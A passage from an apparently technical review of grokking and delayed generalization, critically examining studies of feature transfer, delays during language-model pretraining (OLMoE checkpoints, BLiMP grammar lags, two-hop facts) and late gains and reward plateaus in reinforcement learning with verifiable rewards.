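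The argument begins with a network of three hidden units. The rule needs four, one for each combination of signs, so this network can't exceed 75% accuracy. Xu and colleagues found that it still learns three of the four useful directions.

Those three units then serve as the embedding for a larger network, reducing each input from 80,000 numbers to three. Without noise, the four kinds of input become:

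| First two numbers | Label | New embedding |
|---|---:|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | (0, 0, −2) |
| −1, −1 | 1 | (0, 0, 2) |
| −1, 1 | −1 | (2, −2, 0) |
| 1, −1 | −1 | (−2, 2, 0) |

The small network gives the noisy inputs so little weight that their effects mostly cancel. For this example, the proof bounds the remaining noise at about 0.2 per coordinate, up to a constant factor, compared with a signal of 2.

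The larger network starts with many hidden units pointing in each direction. About half of them raise the output and half lower it, so their effects nearly cancel. The first training step moves these two groups in opposite directions, and the difference between them gives the output the correct sign. With high probability, this step both fits all *n* training examples and reduces the test error to at most e^(−*c* log² *n*), where *c* is a positive constant.

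The proof assumes that the small network has already learned the features. Xu and colleagues showed only by experiment that the small network learns them and suppresses the noise. When the small network had only one hidden unit, the larger network received a single number per input. Both labels occurred on both sides of zero, so the larger network couldn't learn the rule.

### Finding the right features before training

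In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) calculated the useful features from the task itself, without first training a network that groks. Their main task combines two rearrangements of five objects by applying one after the other. There are 120 possible rearrangements, and the training set contained 40% of the pairs. A network with one hidden layer fitted its training data by step 390 in all twenty runs, but the median run generalized at step 64,050, a delay ratio of at least 164.

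An embedding contains many vectors with 120 entries, one for each rearrangement. Group theory divides the space of such vectors into blocks, which play the same role as frequencies in modular addition. The sign block encodes only whether a rearrangement needs an even or odd number of swaps, so it can't distinguish the 60 even rearrangements from one another. Jeong and colleagues' "right subspace" consists of complete blocks that together distinguish all 120 rearrangements. The smallest such subspace is a single 16-dimensional block, and two blocks qualify.

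Keeping the embedding inside this subspace throughout training eliminated the delay in all twenty runs, and the median run generalized at step 150. When the embedding started in the subspace but could then change freely, generalization occurred at steps 240 to 270. The second experiment is closer to fine-tuning because it changes only the starting weights. The effect didn't require weight decay.

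A partial head start helped too. Jeong and colleagues define the alignment α₀ as the share of the initial embedding's squared norm that lies in the right subspace. It is about 16/120, or 0.133, for random weights. They found that the generalization step τ followed

τ = t₀ + Cα₀^(−p),

where t₀, C and p are fitted constants. They fitted this curve only to networks with an improved starting alignment, and it predicted a median of 63,158 steps for ordinary networks, 1.4% below the observed value. With the fitted exponent of 3.2, doubling the alignment cuts the part of the delay above t₀ to about a ninth. A second set of runs gave an exponent of 4.4, which would cut it to about a twentieth, so the general relationship is more reliable than the exact numbers.

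As a control, Jeong and colleagues rotated the starting embedding by the same amounts toward a random 16-dimensional subspace, and the delay didn't change. Concentrating the embedding in fewer dimensions therefore doesn't help unless they are the right ones.

Rotating the embedding toward the right subspace during otherwise ordinary runs also shortened the delay, by a factor of 2.2 when done at step 5,000 and 1.4 at step 30,000. This is good evidence that better alignment causes earlier generalization. In runs without any intervention, the networks relied on the wrong feature for much of the delay. At step 10,000, the sign block accounted for 96% of the group-structured part of the output, although it alone can't give an accuracy above 1/60.

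Two limits matter for fine-tuning. When Jeong and colleagues trained in small batches instead of using the whole training set at each step, ordinary networks generalized almost as soon as they fitted the data, so poor starting features don't guarantee grokking. The right subspace still made the networks generalize 74 times sooner. The calculation also requires the group structure to be directly visible in the input, so it can't measure how well a language model's features suit an ordinary task.

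### When general number features don't help

*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) tested useful and misleading structure in a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition. An extra loss term pushed the network to group number pairs by their sum, by their difference or at random. Only grouping by sum made grokking happen sooner. The network still grokked with grouping by difference, but random grouping prevented it. Random structure was harmless in the rotation experiment by Jeong and colleagues, perhaps because they imposed it only at the start of training, with no loss term to maintain it.

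Xu and colleagues came closer to fine-tuning by using number embeddings from a pretrained OpenAI text model. They trained a small feed-forward network on 25% of the addition table modulo 113 with four different embeddings.

- An arbitrary symbol for each number produced clear grokking.
- The OpenAI embeddings also produced clear grokking.
- Binary digits let the network improve continuously.
- Sines and cosines with periods suited to modulus 113 let it memorize and generalize at the same time.

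Xu and colleagues chose the learning rate, weight decay and initial weight size that were fastest for each embedding. The decay time constant happened to be 100 steps for the last three embeddings, so different rates of decay can't explain why only the OpenAI version had a delay. Its larger initial weights might have contributed, but smaller ones were slower in that search.

Ordinary number features may suit modular addition poorly because sums wrap around. In ordinary addition, 60 + 70 gives an even answer that ends in 0, but modulo 113 the answer is 17, which is odd and ends in 7. Features that track decimal digits would therefore be less useful in modular addition. Xu and colleagues didn't check which features the OpenAI embeddings contained, so this is only a plausible explanation. Binary digits helped with modular addition but not modular multiplication, which is another reason to judge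 an embedding by the task.

### A prediction for fine-tuning

The transfer experiments fit the lazy-to-rich prediction that a fine-tuned model should generalize without delay when pretraining has supplied the features a rule needs, but may generalize only after a long delay when pretraining has supplied none or the wrong ones. In the second case, the model might instead find the features while it is still fitting the training data, or never find them.

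Tests on pretrained language models support the first part of this prediction. The best direct evidence on timing comes from the grammar experiments, where mT5 already followed the tree rule at the first tests. Zhou and colleagues gave evidence about the cause by identifying the useful number features and showing that pretrained embeddings helped an otherwise randomly initialized network. The evidence for the second part comes from small networks. Xu and colleagues used embeddings from a pretrained model but didn't fine-tune that model.

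Researchers could test the role of inherited representations with addition modulo 100 and modulo 101. The two tables are almost the same size, with 10,000 and 10,201 pairs. Modulo 100, the answer is the last two digits of the ordinary sum, so a pretrained model's decimal features remain useful. Those features are less reliable modulo 101, where 60 + 70 is 29. The model could still add normally and subtract 101 when necessary, so a third version should replace the numbers with arbitrary symbols to prevent this.

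If the match between features and task controls the delay, the first version should show no delay and the third should show the longest. A similar delay in all three would be strong evidence against this prediction. The experiment would need to track training and held-out accuracy throughout each run. Repeating the runs with several batch sizes would test whether small batches had hidden the effect.

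## Delayed generalization during pretraining

The grammar experiments suggested that any delay in learning the tree rule happens during pretraining, not fine-tuning. Some developers publish checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining), so researchers can look for such delays directly. Grokking is harder to define in pretraining, though, because a language model reads most of its pretraining text only about once, so it never fits a small training set perfectly and then keeps training on it.

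### Ten checkpoints of OLMoE

Li, Fan and Zhou (2026) studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts language model with 7 billion weights, from step 5,000 to step 1.1 million. Their paper, *Grokking in Pretraining?*, is the conference version of *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*. Each layer of OLMoE contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them to process each token.

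For each of four areas (mathematics, code, commonsense and chemistry), they took 10,000 passages from the pretraining text and 10,000 test questions. They then followed three steps to look for delayed generalization.

1. They dated the memorization of each passage. A passage counted as memorized from the first checkpoint at which its loss was below a threshold and within 0.05 of its final value, provided that both stayed true at every later checkpoint.
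2. They dated the learning of each question. A question counted as learned from the checkpoint after which the model answered it correctly more than 80% of the time, with at most one error.
3. They grouped the passages and the questions by these dates. A small text-embedding model measured how similar the groups were in content, and a matching algorithm paired each group of passages with one group of questions.

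Raw checkpoints follow instructions poorly, so the researchers fine-tuned the checkpoint with LoRA for three epochs before each test. For mathematics, they fine-tuned on MetaMathQA, a set of math problems.

Li and colleagues show four pairs of groups, all from mathematics. The delay ratios are calculated from their dates.

| Passages memorized (step) | Questions learned (step) | Delay (steps) | Delay ratio |
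|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5,000 | 125,000 | 120,000 | 25 |
| 125,000 | 490,000 | 365,000 | 3.9 |
| 245,000 | 615,000 | 370,000 | 2.5 |
| 370,000 | 855,000 | 485,000 | 2.3 |

They call this local grokking because the timing differs between groups. They found no global grokking across all the data. On whole benchmarks, accuracy began to rise steadily only after the model had memorized a certain amount of text. Mathematics and code required much more memorized text than commonsense and chemistry did.

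They also conclude that passages memorized later have longer delays. The delays are longer in steps, but shorter relative to the time taken to memorize the passages. The timings are imprecise because the checkpoints are about 120,000 steps apart. In the first pair, the model could have learned the questions soon after step 5,000, so the true delay might be close to zero.

### How grouping the questions creates a jump

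Accuracy on each group of questions rises steeply, but much of the steepness comes from how Li and colleagues formed the groups. If a model learned 1,000 questions at a steady rate, 100 at each of ten checkpoints, and never forgot any, its overall accuracy would rise in a straight line. But its accuracy on the 100 questions it learned at the sixth checkpoint would be 0% at the first five checkpoints and 100% from then on. Every group would show a jump like this, even though the model learned steadily.

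The delay could also be partly an artifact. If we matched ten groups of questions to ten groups of passages at random, the four earliest groups of passages would all come before their questions about 26% of the time, because most checkpoints come later. The order of the groups is better evidence, because random matching would make all four delays positive and put the questions in the same order as the passages only 2.5% of the time.

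Even so, the order doesn't show that memorizing the passages led to learning the questions. Simple passages probably resemble simple questions, and a model is likely to learn both early. The paper has no comparison with the delays of randomly matched groups of similar difficulty, which would help separate these explanations.

### Low loss on text the model has barely seen

The modular-addition network memorized its training pairs through thousands of repetitions, but OLMoE's training did not repeat passages that often. At step 5,000, OLMoE had completed less than 0.5% of the training steps up to the last checkpoint. If the sampled passages are spread evenly through training, it had not yet been trained on most of the passages that count as memorized by then.

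Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss on a passage can stabilize before the model trains on it, and that earlier work might have called this generalization. This undermines the comparison with grokking, because a low loss on text the model hasn't trained on means it has learned to predict that kind of text. The delay in the first pair is therefore mostly between learning to predict mathematical writing and learning to solve math problems, which are both kinds of generalization.

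The loss isn't especially low either. They set the threshold separately for each area so that 20–25% of the passages would count as memorized before the final checkpoint. For chemistry, they tested thresholds from 1.5 to 2.0. A loss of 2.0 means the model gives the correct tokens a geometric mean probability of e⁻², or about 14%, and a loss of 1.5 means about 22%. If the model had stored a passage word for word, these probabilities would be close to 100%.

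When the order of the training data is known, memorization can be measured better by comparing the loss on passages the model has just been trained on with the loss on similar passages it hasn't reached yet. Only the difference between the two losses would be due to training on those passages.

A more basic problem is that the training data keep changing. In the second pair, OLMoE trained on another 365,000 batches, mostly new text, between memorizing the passages and learning to answer the questions, so it could have learned to answer them from the new text. In the addition experiment, the network saw no new examples during the plateau, so its later success had to come from the data it had already fitted.

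In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira and colleagues object that fine-tuning before each test leaves it unclear whether the changes come from pretraining alone, and point out that the OLMoE study has no validation split. Li and colleagues repeated part of their commonsense analysis with thin matrices twice as wide and got similar results, but that doesn't show how the checkpoints would perform without fine-tuning.

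### Routes through the experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router's choices form a route through the layers, which gives researchers an unusual way to observe the model's internal changes. Li and colleagues used two measures to track these routes after the loss on a passage had leveled off.

The first measure compares the routes of two passages. For each layer, it lists the experts in order of use until they account for 70% of the routing weight. It then counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other. For a model with three layers, the routes might be:

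- Passage A: experts 3 and 1, then 7, then 2
- Passage B: experts 3 and 1, then 5, then 4

The distance is 2, because two experts have to change. If passage B later uses expert 7 in the second layer, the distance falls to 1.

In OLMoE, nearly all passages took similar routes at first. The routes became less similar as the model learned, then those of related passages became more similar after their loss had settled. The distance between routes changed most in the early layers and increased in the last layer. The overall change was small, and the average distance across all areas stayed between roughly 525 and 555 edits.

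The second measure, called pathway consistency, follows a single passage. It represents each layer's choice of experts as a weighted sum of vectors, and calculates the cosine similarity between neighboring layers, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the formula is

C = 1 − (average similarity / largest similarity).

If the similarities are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6, C is 1 − 0.6/0.8, or 0.25. If all three are 0.8, C is 0. A smoother route therefore has a lower C, as the paper notes when it defines the measure. But it then reports that consistency rises with test accuracy and interprets the rise as smoother routing. If the results use the printed formula, the routes became less smooth as the model improved. The researchers may have reversed the sign, but the paper doesn't mention it.

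Both measures track test accuracy closely. Across the four areas, the correlation with accuracy was between −0.93 and −0.98 for distance and between 0.92 and 0.99 for consistency, compared with −0.07 to 0.79 for training loss. Li and colleagues therefore recommend the two measures as a way to monitor generalization that requires almost no extra computation.

These rank correlations probably come from only four to six checkpoints, judging by their values, because the analysis leaves out the checkpoints before accuracy began its steady rise. Over so few points, almost anything that changes steadily during training will correlate strongly with accuracy. The number of training steps would probably correlate about as well, so a useful monitor should outperform it.

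They also offer a theoretical reason why shared routes might help. They prove a limit on the test error of a one-layer mixture-of-experts model, and part of that limit depends on the effective dimension, which is roughly the number of independent patterns the model can fit. If the matrix of similarities between training inputs has eigenvalues μ₁, μ₂ and so on, the effective dimension is

μ₁/(μ₁ + λ) + μ₂/(μ₂ + λ) + …,

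where λ is the strength of regularization. Take two inputs and λ = 1. If the inputs use different experts and have no similarity to each other, both eigenvalues are 1 and the effective dimension is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If they share an expert that treats them identically, the eigenvalues are 2 and 0, and the effective dimension falls to 2/3.

The proof assumes a fixed router and experts whose weights barely move (lazy training). It can therefore help compare two fixed routers, but it doesn't explain why OLMoE's routes changed or predict when its test accuracy would rise.

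### Replies to objections

The conference paper responds to two objections. The first is that routes may have become more similar for reasons unrelated to learning, since OLMoE's training also encourages the model to use its experts evenly. Li and colleagues found that the distance between mathematics and code passages did not fall steadily, as it should have if routes were becoming more similar in general. How evenly the model used its experts explained only about 6% of the variation in distance across 141,530 pairs of passages.

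The other objection is that the researchers studied only one model, OLMoE. They reply that it was the only large mixture-of-experts model with a full set of public checkpoints. They also trained nanoMoE, which has 55 million weights, on about 25 billion tokens. Related passages again took more similar routes through the model after their loss had settled, and both measures correlated strongly with accuracy. They tested nanoMoE without fine-tuning it first, which partly answers the concern about LoRA.

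To support the claim that routing matters in other models, they cite work from their own group in which encouraging related inputs to take similar routes improved a model's answers. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the experiments changed the routes. But the models had already finished pretraining, so the results don't show what caused a delay during it.

The appendices of *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* show that the fall in distance doesn't depend on the exact thresholds for memorization or expert use. But all these checks concern routing, so they don't test whether the delay between memorizing passages and learning questions is real.

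### Grammar in phrases the model hasn't seen

Muckatira and colleagues compared test examples of the same kind, which avoids pairing passages with questions. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights on web text for 2,000 steps, saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, and tested each checkpoint on pairs of sentences from BLiMP, a collection of grammar tests. In one pair, the correct sentence has "this sketch" and the incorrect one has "this sketches". The model is right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50% on average.

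They searched the training text for the phrase containing the contrast in each pair. Pairs with either version appearing word for word formed the exposed group, which served as a training set, and the rest formed the unexposed group, which served as a validation set. The unexposed group tests new phrases rather than new grammar, because the model had usually seen the same grammatical rule with other words.

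The main results come from three runs of the 60-million-weight model. The lag is the number of training steps between the model reaching 80% accuracy on the exposed pairs and reaching 80% on the unexposed pairs.

| Grammatical contrast | Exposed pairs | Unexposed pairs | Lag across runs (steps) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| this sketch / this sketches | 873 | 127 | 100–500 |
| Paula references / Paula reference | 383 | 617 | 300–500 |
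| students perform / student perform | 476 | 524 | 300–900 |
| the mushroom went / the mushroom gone | 234 | 766 | 500–600 |
| there is soon to / there is willing to | 254 | 681 | 400–500 |

In the third row, one run never reached 80% on the unexposed pairs. For the other contrasts, the median times and lags give delay ratios of roughly 1.4 to 3, well below those of the standard grokking experiments. The larger and smaller models generally also showed a lag.

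To check that the lags weren't due to chance differences between groups, the researchers randomly divided the same pairs 1,000 times, keeping the group sizes the same. Random groups rarely had such a long lag. But the five contrasts are a selected sample. Only six of BLiMP's 67 sets of pairs met the experiment's requirements, such as being neither too easy nor too hard, and the researchers dropped one of those six because it showed no lag. The results therefore don't show that models learn most grammar with a delay.

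Random groups also can't show that exposure caused the lag. Phrases that appear in the training text tend to contain common words, and a model may learn to use common words correctly sooner. Muckatira and colleagues cite evidence that word frequency has little effect on fully trained models' grammar test scores, but frequency could matter much more in the first 2,000 steps. A better control would compare exposed and unexposed phrases made of equally common words.

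The exposed group also includes some pairs too early. A pair belongs to it if its phrase appears anywhere in the 2,000 steps, so a pair whose phrase first appears at step 1,900 counts as exposed from the beginning. Moving each pair into the group only when its phrase appears would give a more accurate lag.

The model was also still learning rapidly. Its training loss fell from 7.59 at step 100 to 4.91 at step 600 and 4.00 at step 2,000, so it had not already fitted its data before it generalized. The improvement was fairly gradual when measured by the difference in log probability between the correct and incorrect sentences. For "Paula references", it averaged −0.05 at step 100, 0.60 at step 400, 1.89 at step 600 and 2.63 at step 2,000. "Delayed generalization" is a fair description of these results.

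They also looked for internal changes. During the lag, the number of bits needed to encode the unexposed phrases fell sharply, which they take as a sign that the model was learning the grammatical pattern. But about three-quarters of the fall in overall training loss between steps 100 and 2,000 happened by step 600, so the model was getting better at predicting almost any phrase at that time.

In the "this sketch" test, attention from the noun to "this" rose by about 0.8, out of a maximum of 1, in one attention head. Different heads changed most for other contrasts. Muckatira and colleagues didn't disable these heads to see whether accuracy fell, so it is unclear whether the models relied on them.

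### Two-hop answers during pretraining

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) tested the same questions on 557 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 7B, a model whose training data are public. Each question combined two real facts, such as the year of a person's birth and the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in that year. Because they knew the exact order of the data, they could confirm that the person and the answer had never appeared in the same training sequence.

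In 110 cases, OLMo answered both single-fact questions correctly at some point and didn't appear to be guessing. It answered the two-hop question at some point in only 13 of these cases. In 12 of the 13, it did so only after it could answer both single-fact questions.

The two-hop answer came last in 12 of 13 cases, compared with about four if the three abilities had appeared in random order. This is what one would expect if the model combines facts it has already learned, but two-hop questions are also harder, so the answer would tend to come last anyway. In the other 97 cases, the model knew both facts but did not learn to combine them in the rest of the 557,000 steps.

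Results from finished models suggest that the kind of fact matters more than the time available. Among two-hop questions for which GPT-4o knew both facts, it correctly answered 84.5% when the bridge entity was a country but only 5.7% when it was a year. Yang and colleagues suspect that pretraining text more often presents facts about countries together or in combination. This fits the earlier evidence that a model can use a fact as a second hop only if it has learned the fact in a suitable form.

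### From pretraining to a small, repeated dataset

Even if these delays are real, they are weak evidence about whether a fine-tuned model would grok. Pretraining text is mostly new, but it repeats facts and patterns in different words and contexts. OLMo learned the single facts after seeing the relevant entities together many times. A fine-tuning set that repeats the same few sentences has much less variety.

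Pretraining also keeps giving the model new text to learn from. OLMoE's training loss was still above 1.6 after hundreds of thousands of steps, so its gradients still carried information from that text. When a model is fine-tuned on a small dataset, its training loss can fall almost to zero, after which more passes through the same data may change the model very little. Late improvement during pretraining is therefore not a good reason to extend a fine-tuning run whose loss is already near zero.

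For each area, Li and colleagues gave every OLMoE checkpoint the same short LoRA training, and later checkpoints generally performed better afterward. How well a model can perform after fine-tuning thus appears to depend on how far pretraining had progressed. But since every run lasted three epochs, the results don't show whether longer fine-tuning could make up for less pretraining.

Researchers could test the connection to grokking more directly by continuing to train two copies of the same OLMoE checkpoint, one on new text and the other only on text already used in its training. If both copies later improved on the same test questions, the second would have done so without new data, as in grokking. If only the first improved, the delay during pretraining was probably the time it took to reach useful new text.

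## Late gains and sudden jumps in reinforcement learning on language models

In reinforcement learning, a language model trains on its own attempts at solving problems, so its training data keeps changing even if it repeats a single problem. Researchers have compared two patterns in this kind of training with grokking. In one, test scores keep rising after the model has solved its training problem. In the other, the model earns almost no reward for a long time, then quickly begins to succeed.

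### Learning from checked answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several answers to each question and a program checks them. A correct final answer usually earns 1 and any other answer earns 0. Training then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. GRPO, a common method, weights each answer by its advantage:

A = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

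The average and standard deviation cover all answers to the same question. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Learning can therefore stall on questions the model always solves or never solves.

### One training problem

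In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used RLVR to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small math model. One of their training problems was to find the wind speed that puts a certain pressure on a sail. They filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem and sampled eight answers to each copy, so every step used 1,024 attempts.

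Training on the sail problem alone raised the model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 17.6% to 35.0%. Training on a geometry problem instead raised it to 35.7%, almost the same as the 35.9% from training on 1,209 problems.

Training accuracy approached 100% before step 100 for both problems, but the benchmark average kept rising. It gained 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 with the sail problem, and 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 with the geometry problem. Wang and colleagues call this later improvement "post-saturation generalization".

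Overfitting appeared only after about 1,400 steps on the sail problem and 1,800 on the geometry problem. The model's solutions to the training problem then mixed the correct calculation with unreadable text in several languages, but its solutions to test problems remained normal and accurate.

The scores on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, show how much of the improvement came late. The second row gives the share of answers in the required format, with the final result in a marked box.

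| Step (sail problem) | 0 | 20 | 60 | 500 | 1,300 | 1,860 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MATH500 accuracy | 36.0% | 53.8% | 69.8% | 70.4% | 72.2% | 74.0% |
| Answers in the required format | 59.6% | 83.6% | 97.4% | 96.6% | 96.6% | 94.2% |

Accuracy rose by 33.8 points in the first 60 steps and by 4.2 points in the next 1,800. Held-out performance was therefore far above its floor when training accuracy saturated, and the later rise was gradual, so the run fails the second and fourth criteria for grokking. The delay ratio calculated from the best checkpoint is above 15, but this is misleading because most of the gain came early.

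The size of the late gain is also somewhat uncertain. Wang and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 20 steps and reported the best one, which favors scores that are high by chance. The larger gain, for the geometry problem, is measured from step 500, well after training accuracy had saturated.

### Why the gains continue

If every answer to the training problem were correct, GRPO would give the model nothing to learn from. But the training loss included an entropy term, which encourages varied output, so the model still made occasional mistakes. A rare mistake has a large effect because its advantage is strongly negative, for example −2.65 when one answer in eight is wrong.

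Wang and colleagues found that the gradient from the rewards stayed above zero after step 100. Without the entropy term, the benchmark average improved little after step 150. Adding the term raised the average by 2.3 points, and sampling answers more randomly added another 0.8. They suggest that the training problem limits exploration, because the model can try new ways of reasoning but loses reward for those that lead to the wrong answer.

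They also trained the model with different combinations of the loss terms. The table gives the best MATH500 score for each. The KL term keeps the model close to its original version.

| Parts of the loss | MATH500 |
|---|---:|
| Reward | 71.8% |
| Reward and weight decay | 71.4% |
| Reward, weight decay and KL | 70.8% |
| Reward, weight decay, KL and entropy | 74.8% |
| Reward and entropy | 75.6% |
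| Weight decay and KL, without reward | 39.0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the improvement is distinct from grokking because it comes mainly from the reward and doesn't depend on weight decay. Their conclusion is right, but the point about weight decay is a weak argument for it, since some networks grok without weight decay. Removing weight decay was also unlikely to change anything, because its effect was so small. With a learning rate of 0.000001 and a weight decay of 0.01, the decay time constant is 100 million updates, so a run of 2,000 steps with eight updates per step would shrink the weights by about 0.016%.

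Unlike the modular-addition network, the model kept receiving new training text, which is a better reason to distinguish the two cases than the shape of the curve. By step 1,540, the model had written about 1.6 million attempts at the sail problem.

### How much the base model could already do

One math problem contains very little knowledge, so training on it may only bring out an ability the model already had. The base model nearly solved the sail problem before training. In 128 attempts, 58% of its answers were 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place, and 6% were 12.8, the slightly inaccurate answer that earned the reward.

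Much of the gain came from better formatting. Wang and colleagues trained another copy on the sail problem but rewarded any answer in a readable format, right or wrong. That copy averaged 29.2% on the benchmarks, so formatting alone could account for about two-thirds of the gain from 17.6% to 35.0%. Training for 20 steps on the entropy term alone, with no reward, raised MATH500 accuracy from 36.0% to 63.4%.

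The larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B needed even less training. Its average score rose from 22.4% to 37.4%, without changing its weights, when Wang and colleagues put the sail problem and a solution written by the model in the prompt. Training on the same problem with RLVR instead raised the average to 40.2%.

The late gain is harder to attribute to formatting, because the share of correctly formatted answers had leveled off by step 60. The choice of problem also matters, since the average reached only 30.0% when Wang and colleagues reduced the sail problem to its last step, finding the cube root of 2,048. But a better problem could still bring out existing skills more effectively. The model used words such as "recheck" and "rethink" more often late in training, which shows that it wrote solutions differently but doesn't establish that it had developed a new internal mechanism.

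The long late rise may also be specific to certain models. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved by only 1.5 points with the sail problem, and nearly all its runs began to decline before step 200. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained 6.9 points but declined after about 100 steps.

### Hundreds of steps with almost no reward

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied problems that the base model could not solve. They based the problems on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the sequence of colors on their tape. They invented a small programming language for the factories, so the model couldn't have seen solutions in pretraining. A typical task is to accept only robots whose tape contains green, green, red, blue, blue, in that order.

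Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary RLVR failed because every program received zero reward. Sun and colleagues therefore first rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. This reward rose for about 100 steps and then leveled off, with almost no program passing every test.

They then continued training from a checkpoint of this warm-up, switching to a reward for passing all the tests. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs earned it, which is fewer than eight of the 768 programs in each step. The success rate then jumped, and the model eventually solved the whole family of puzzles.

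A second experiment produced a similar curve without a warm-up. The task was to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, and the base model could already solve a few of the easier cases. After a long plateau, training success jumped to about 70% around step 200. Sun and colleagues report the same pattern for other model families, sizes and subjects.

They describe these jumps as grokking, but the runs don't meet the first criterion, because the model can't solve its training problems during the plateau. The delay is in learning the training task, so there are no memorized answers for a general rule to replace.

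After training, the model succeeded 60–70% of the time on problems combining ball-simulation skills it had practiced only separately. Before training, it almost never did. It scored 50–75% on variations one level harder than its training problems, but failed on qualitatively new kinds of motion. The comparison is only between the model before and after training, so it doesn't show whether generalization came later than success on the training problems.

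Part of the jump may also come from the strict scoring. If a puzzle had 20 independent tests, raising the chance of passing each one from 80% to 95% would raise the chance of passing them all from 1% to 36%. Real tests are rarely independent, so the true effect is probably smaller.

### A theorem about gaps in difficulty

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, prove that large gaps in difficulty can produce such plateaus. Their model starts in one of *d* states and applies a list of transitions in order. It can already apply a single transition, but it has to learn which one to attend to at each step, and it is rewarded only for the correct final state.

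Training mixes problems of different lengths, each *R* times as long as the one before. Call a length mastered when the model solves it 99% of the time, and visible when it solves it 1% of the time. If *R* is large (formally, if it grows with *d*), the time between mastering one length and seeing visible success on the next is

T = Θ̃( (L_max / η) · d^(C−1) ).

Here L_max is the longest length, η is the learning rate and *C* is a constant that measures how strongly the pretrained part of the model responds to the right transition. The tilde on Θ means the formula also leaves out logarithmic factors. Once the model begins to succeed visibly, it reaches mastery comparatively quickly.

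If *R* is instead a moderate constant of at least 2, the delay is at most of order

(L_max / η) · d^((1 − C/(C+R))·C − 1).

With *C* = 4 and *R* = 2, the exponent of *d* falls from 3 to 1/3, so a smoother range of difficulty removes most of the plateau.

To see why, suppose there are 1,000 states and *C* = 4. At each step, the model gives the correct next state a weight of 1,000^(4a), where *a* is the share of attention on the right transition. It uses the same formula for the state that each wrong transition leads to, with that transition's share of attention as *a*, and gives every other state a weight of 1.

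Suppose that in a four-step problem, the right transition gets three times as much attention as each of the three wrong ones, or half of the total. The correct state then has a weight of 1,000,000, the three wrong transitions have weights of 100 each, and the other 996 states have a combined weight of 996. The model is right 99.87% of the time at each step and 99.5% of the time over all four. In a longer problem, the same three-to-one preference gives the right transition a smaller share of the attention, because there are more wrong transitions, and the model has to get more steps right.

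| Attention on the right transition, relative to each wrong one | 4 steps | 8 steps | 40 steps |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 times | 90% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 3 times | 99.5% | 14% | 0.1% |
| 4 times | 99.9% | 69% | 0.1% |
| 19 times | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 1% |
| 30 times | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 78% |

(Guessing is right 0.1% of the time.)

Huang and colleagues show that the learning signal from problems of length *L* is roughly proportional to Δ^L · (1 − Δ), where Δ is close to the chance of getting a single step right. The signal is tiny when the model almost never or almost always solves the problem.

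With training on 4 and 8 steps, the eight-step problems supply most of the signal before the four-step signal fades. Their signal is already more than 20 times as strong when the attention ratio reaches 3. With training on 4 and 40 steps, the four-step problems supply most of the signal until the ratio reaches about 15, and by then their signal is about 13,000 times weaker than it was at a ratio of 3. The model still improves during the plateau, but very slowly, and the reward for long problems doesn't reflect the improvement.

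Experiments on multiplication agree with much of this. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct learned to multiply three-digit or four-digit numbers when trained on either length alone, but it scored zero for all 1,000 steps when trained only on five-digit numbers. When the training set included every length from three to nine digits, the model learned progressively longer multiplications. When the set included only lengths of three, six and nine digits, progress stalled for long periods and the model's score on the longest multiplications stayed at zero. These wide-gap runs therefore support the predicted plateau better than the predicted jump.

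The theorem doesn't show that the plateau is grokking, because it describes training on the average of all possible problems, with no fixed set to memorize and no separate test set. The long problems are part of training, and the model hasn't solved them yet. The theorem is also less clearly an explanation of the Manufactoria result, because those puzzles came from one family and didn't form a sequence of increasing lengths.

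### What ends a plateau

When a model fails every attempt, a more elaborate reward may not help. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches, each ten nodes long. They tried a version of GRPO and three methods meant to give more detailed feedback or encourage more varied answers, but the reward stayed at zero with all four.

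Two of the methods judge an intermediate step by whether it changes the chance of success. If no attempt succeeds, no step changes that chance, so the step-by-step feedback is also zero. When Prakash and Buvanesh used a stronger model to estimate the chance of success, about half the steps received feedback, but the trained model still failed. The share of tests passed worked better as a first reward for Manufactoria because a program can pass some tests without solving the whole problem.

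Adding easier problems ended the plateau on the graph task. When graphs with five branches of five nodes made up half of the training set, the model learned to solve the original task with no change to the algorithm. A model trained only on these smaller graphs solved about 65% of the large ones, more than enough to start earning rewards on them.

Other easy graphs did not help. When the easy graphs had two long branches, the model learned to try two branches and stop. When they had five branches of two nodes each, it could look up the answer without learning to search. In both cases it solved the easy half of the training set and none of the hard half.

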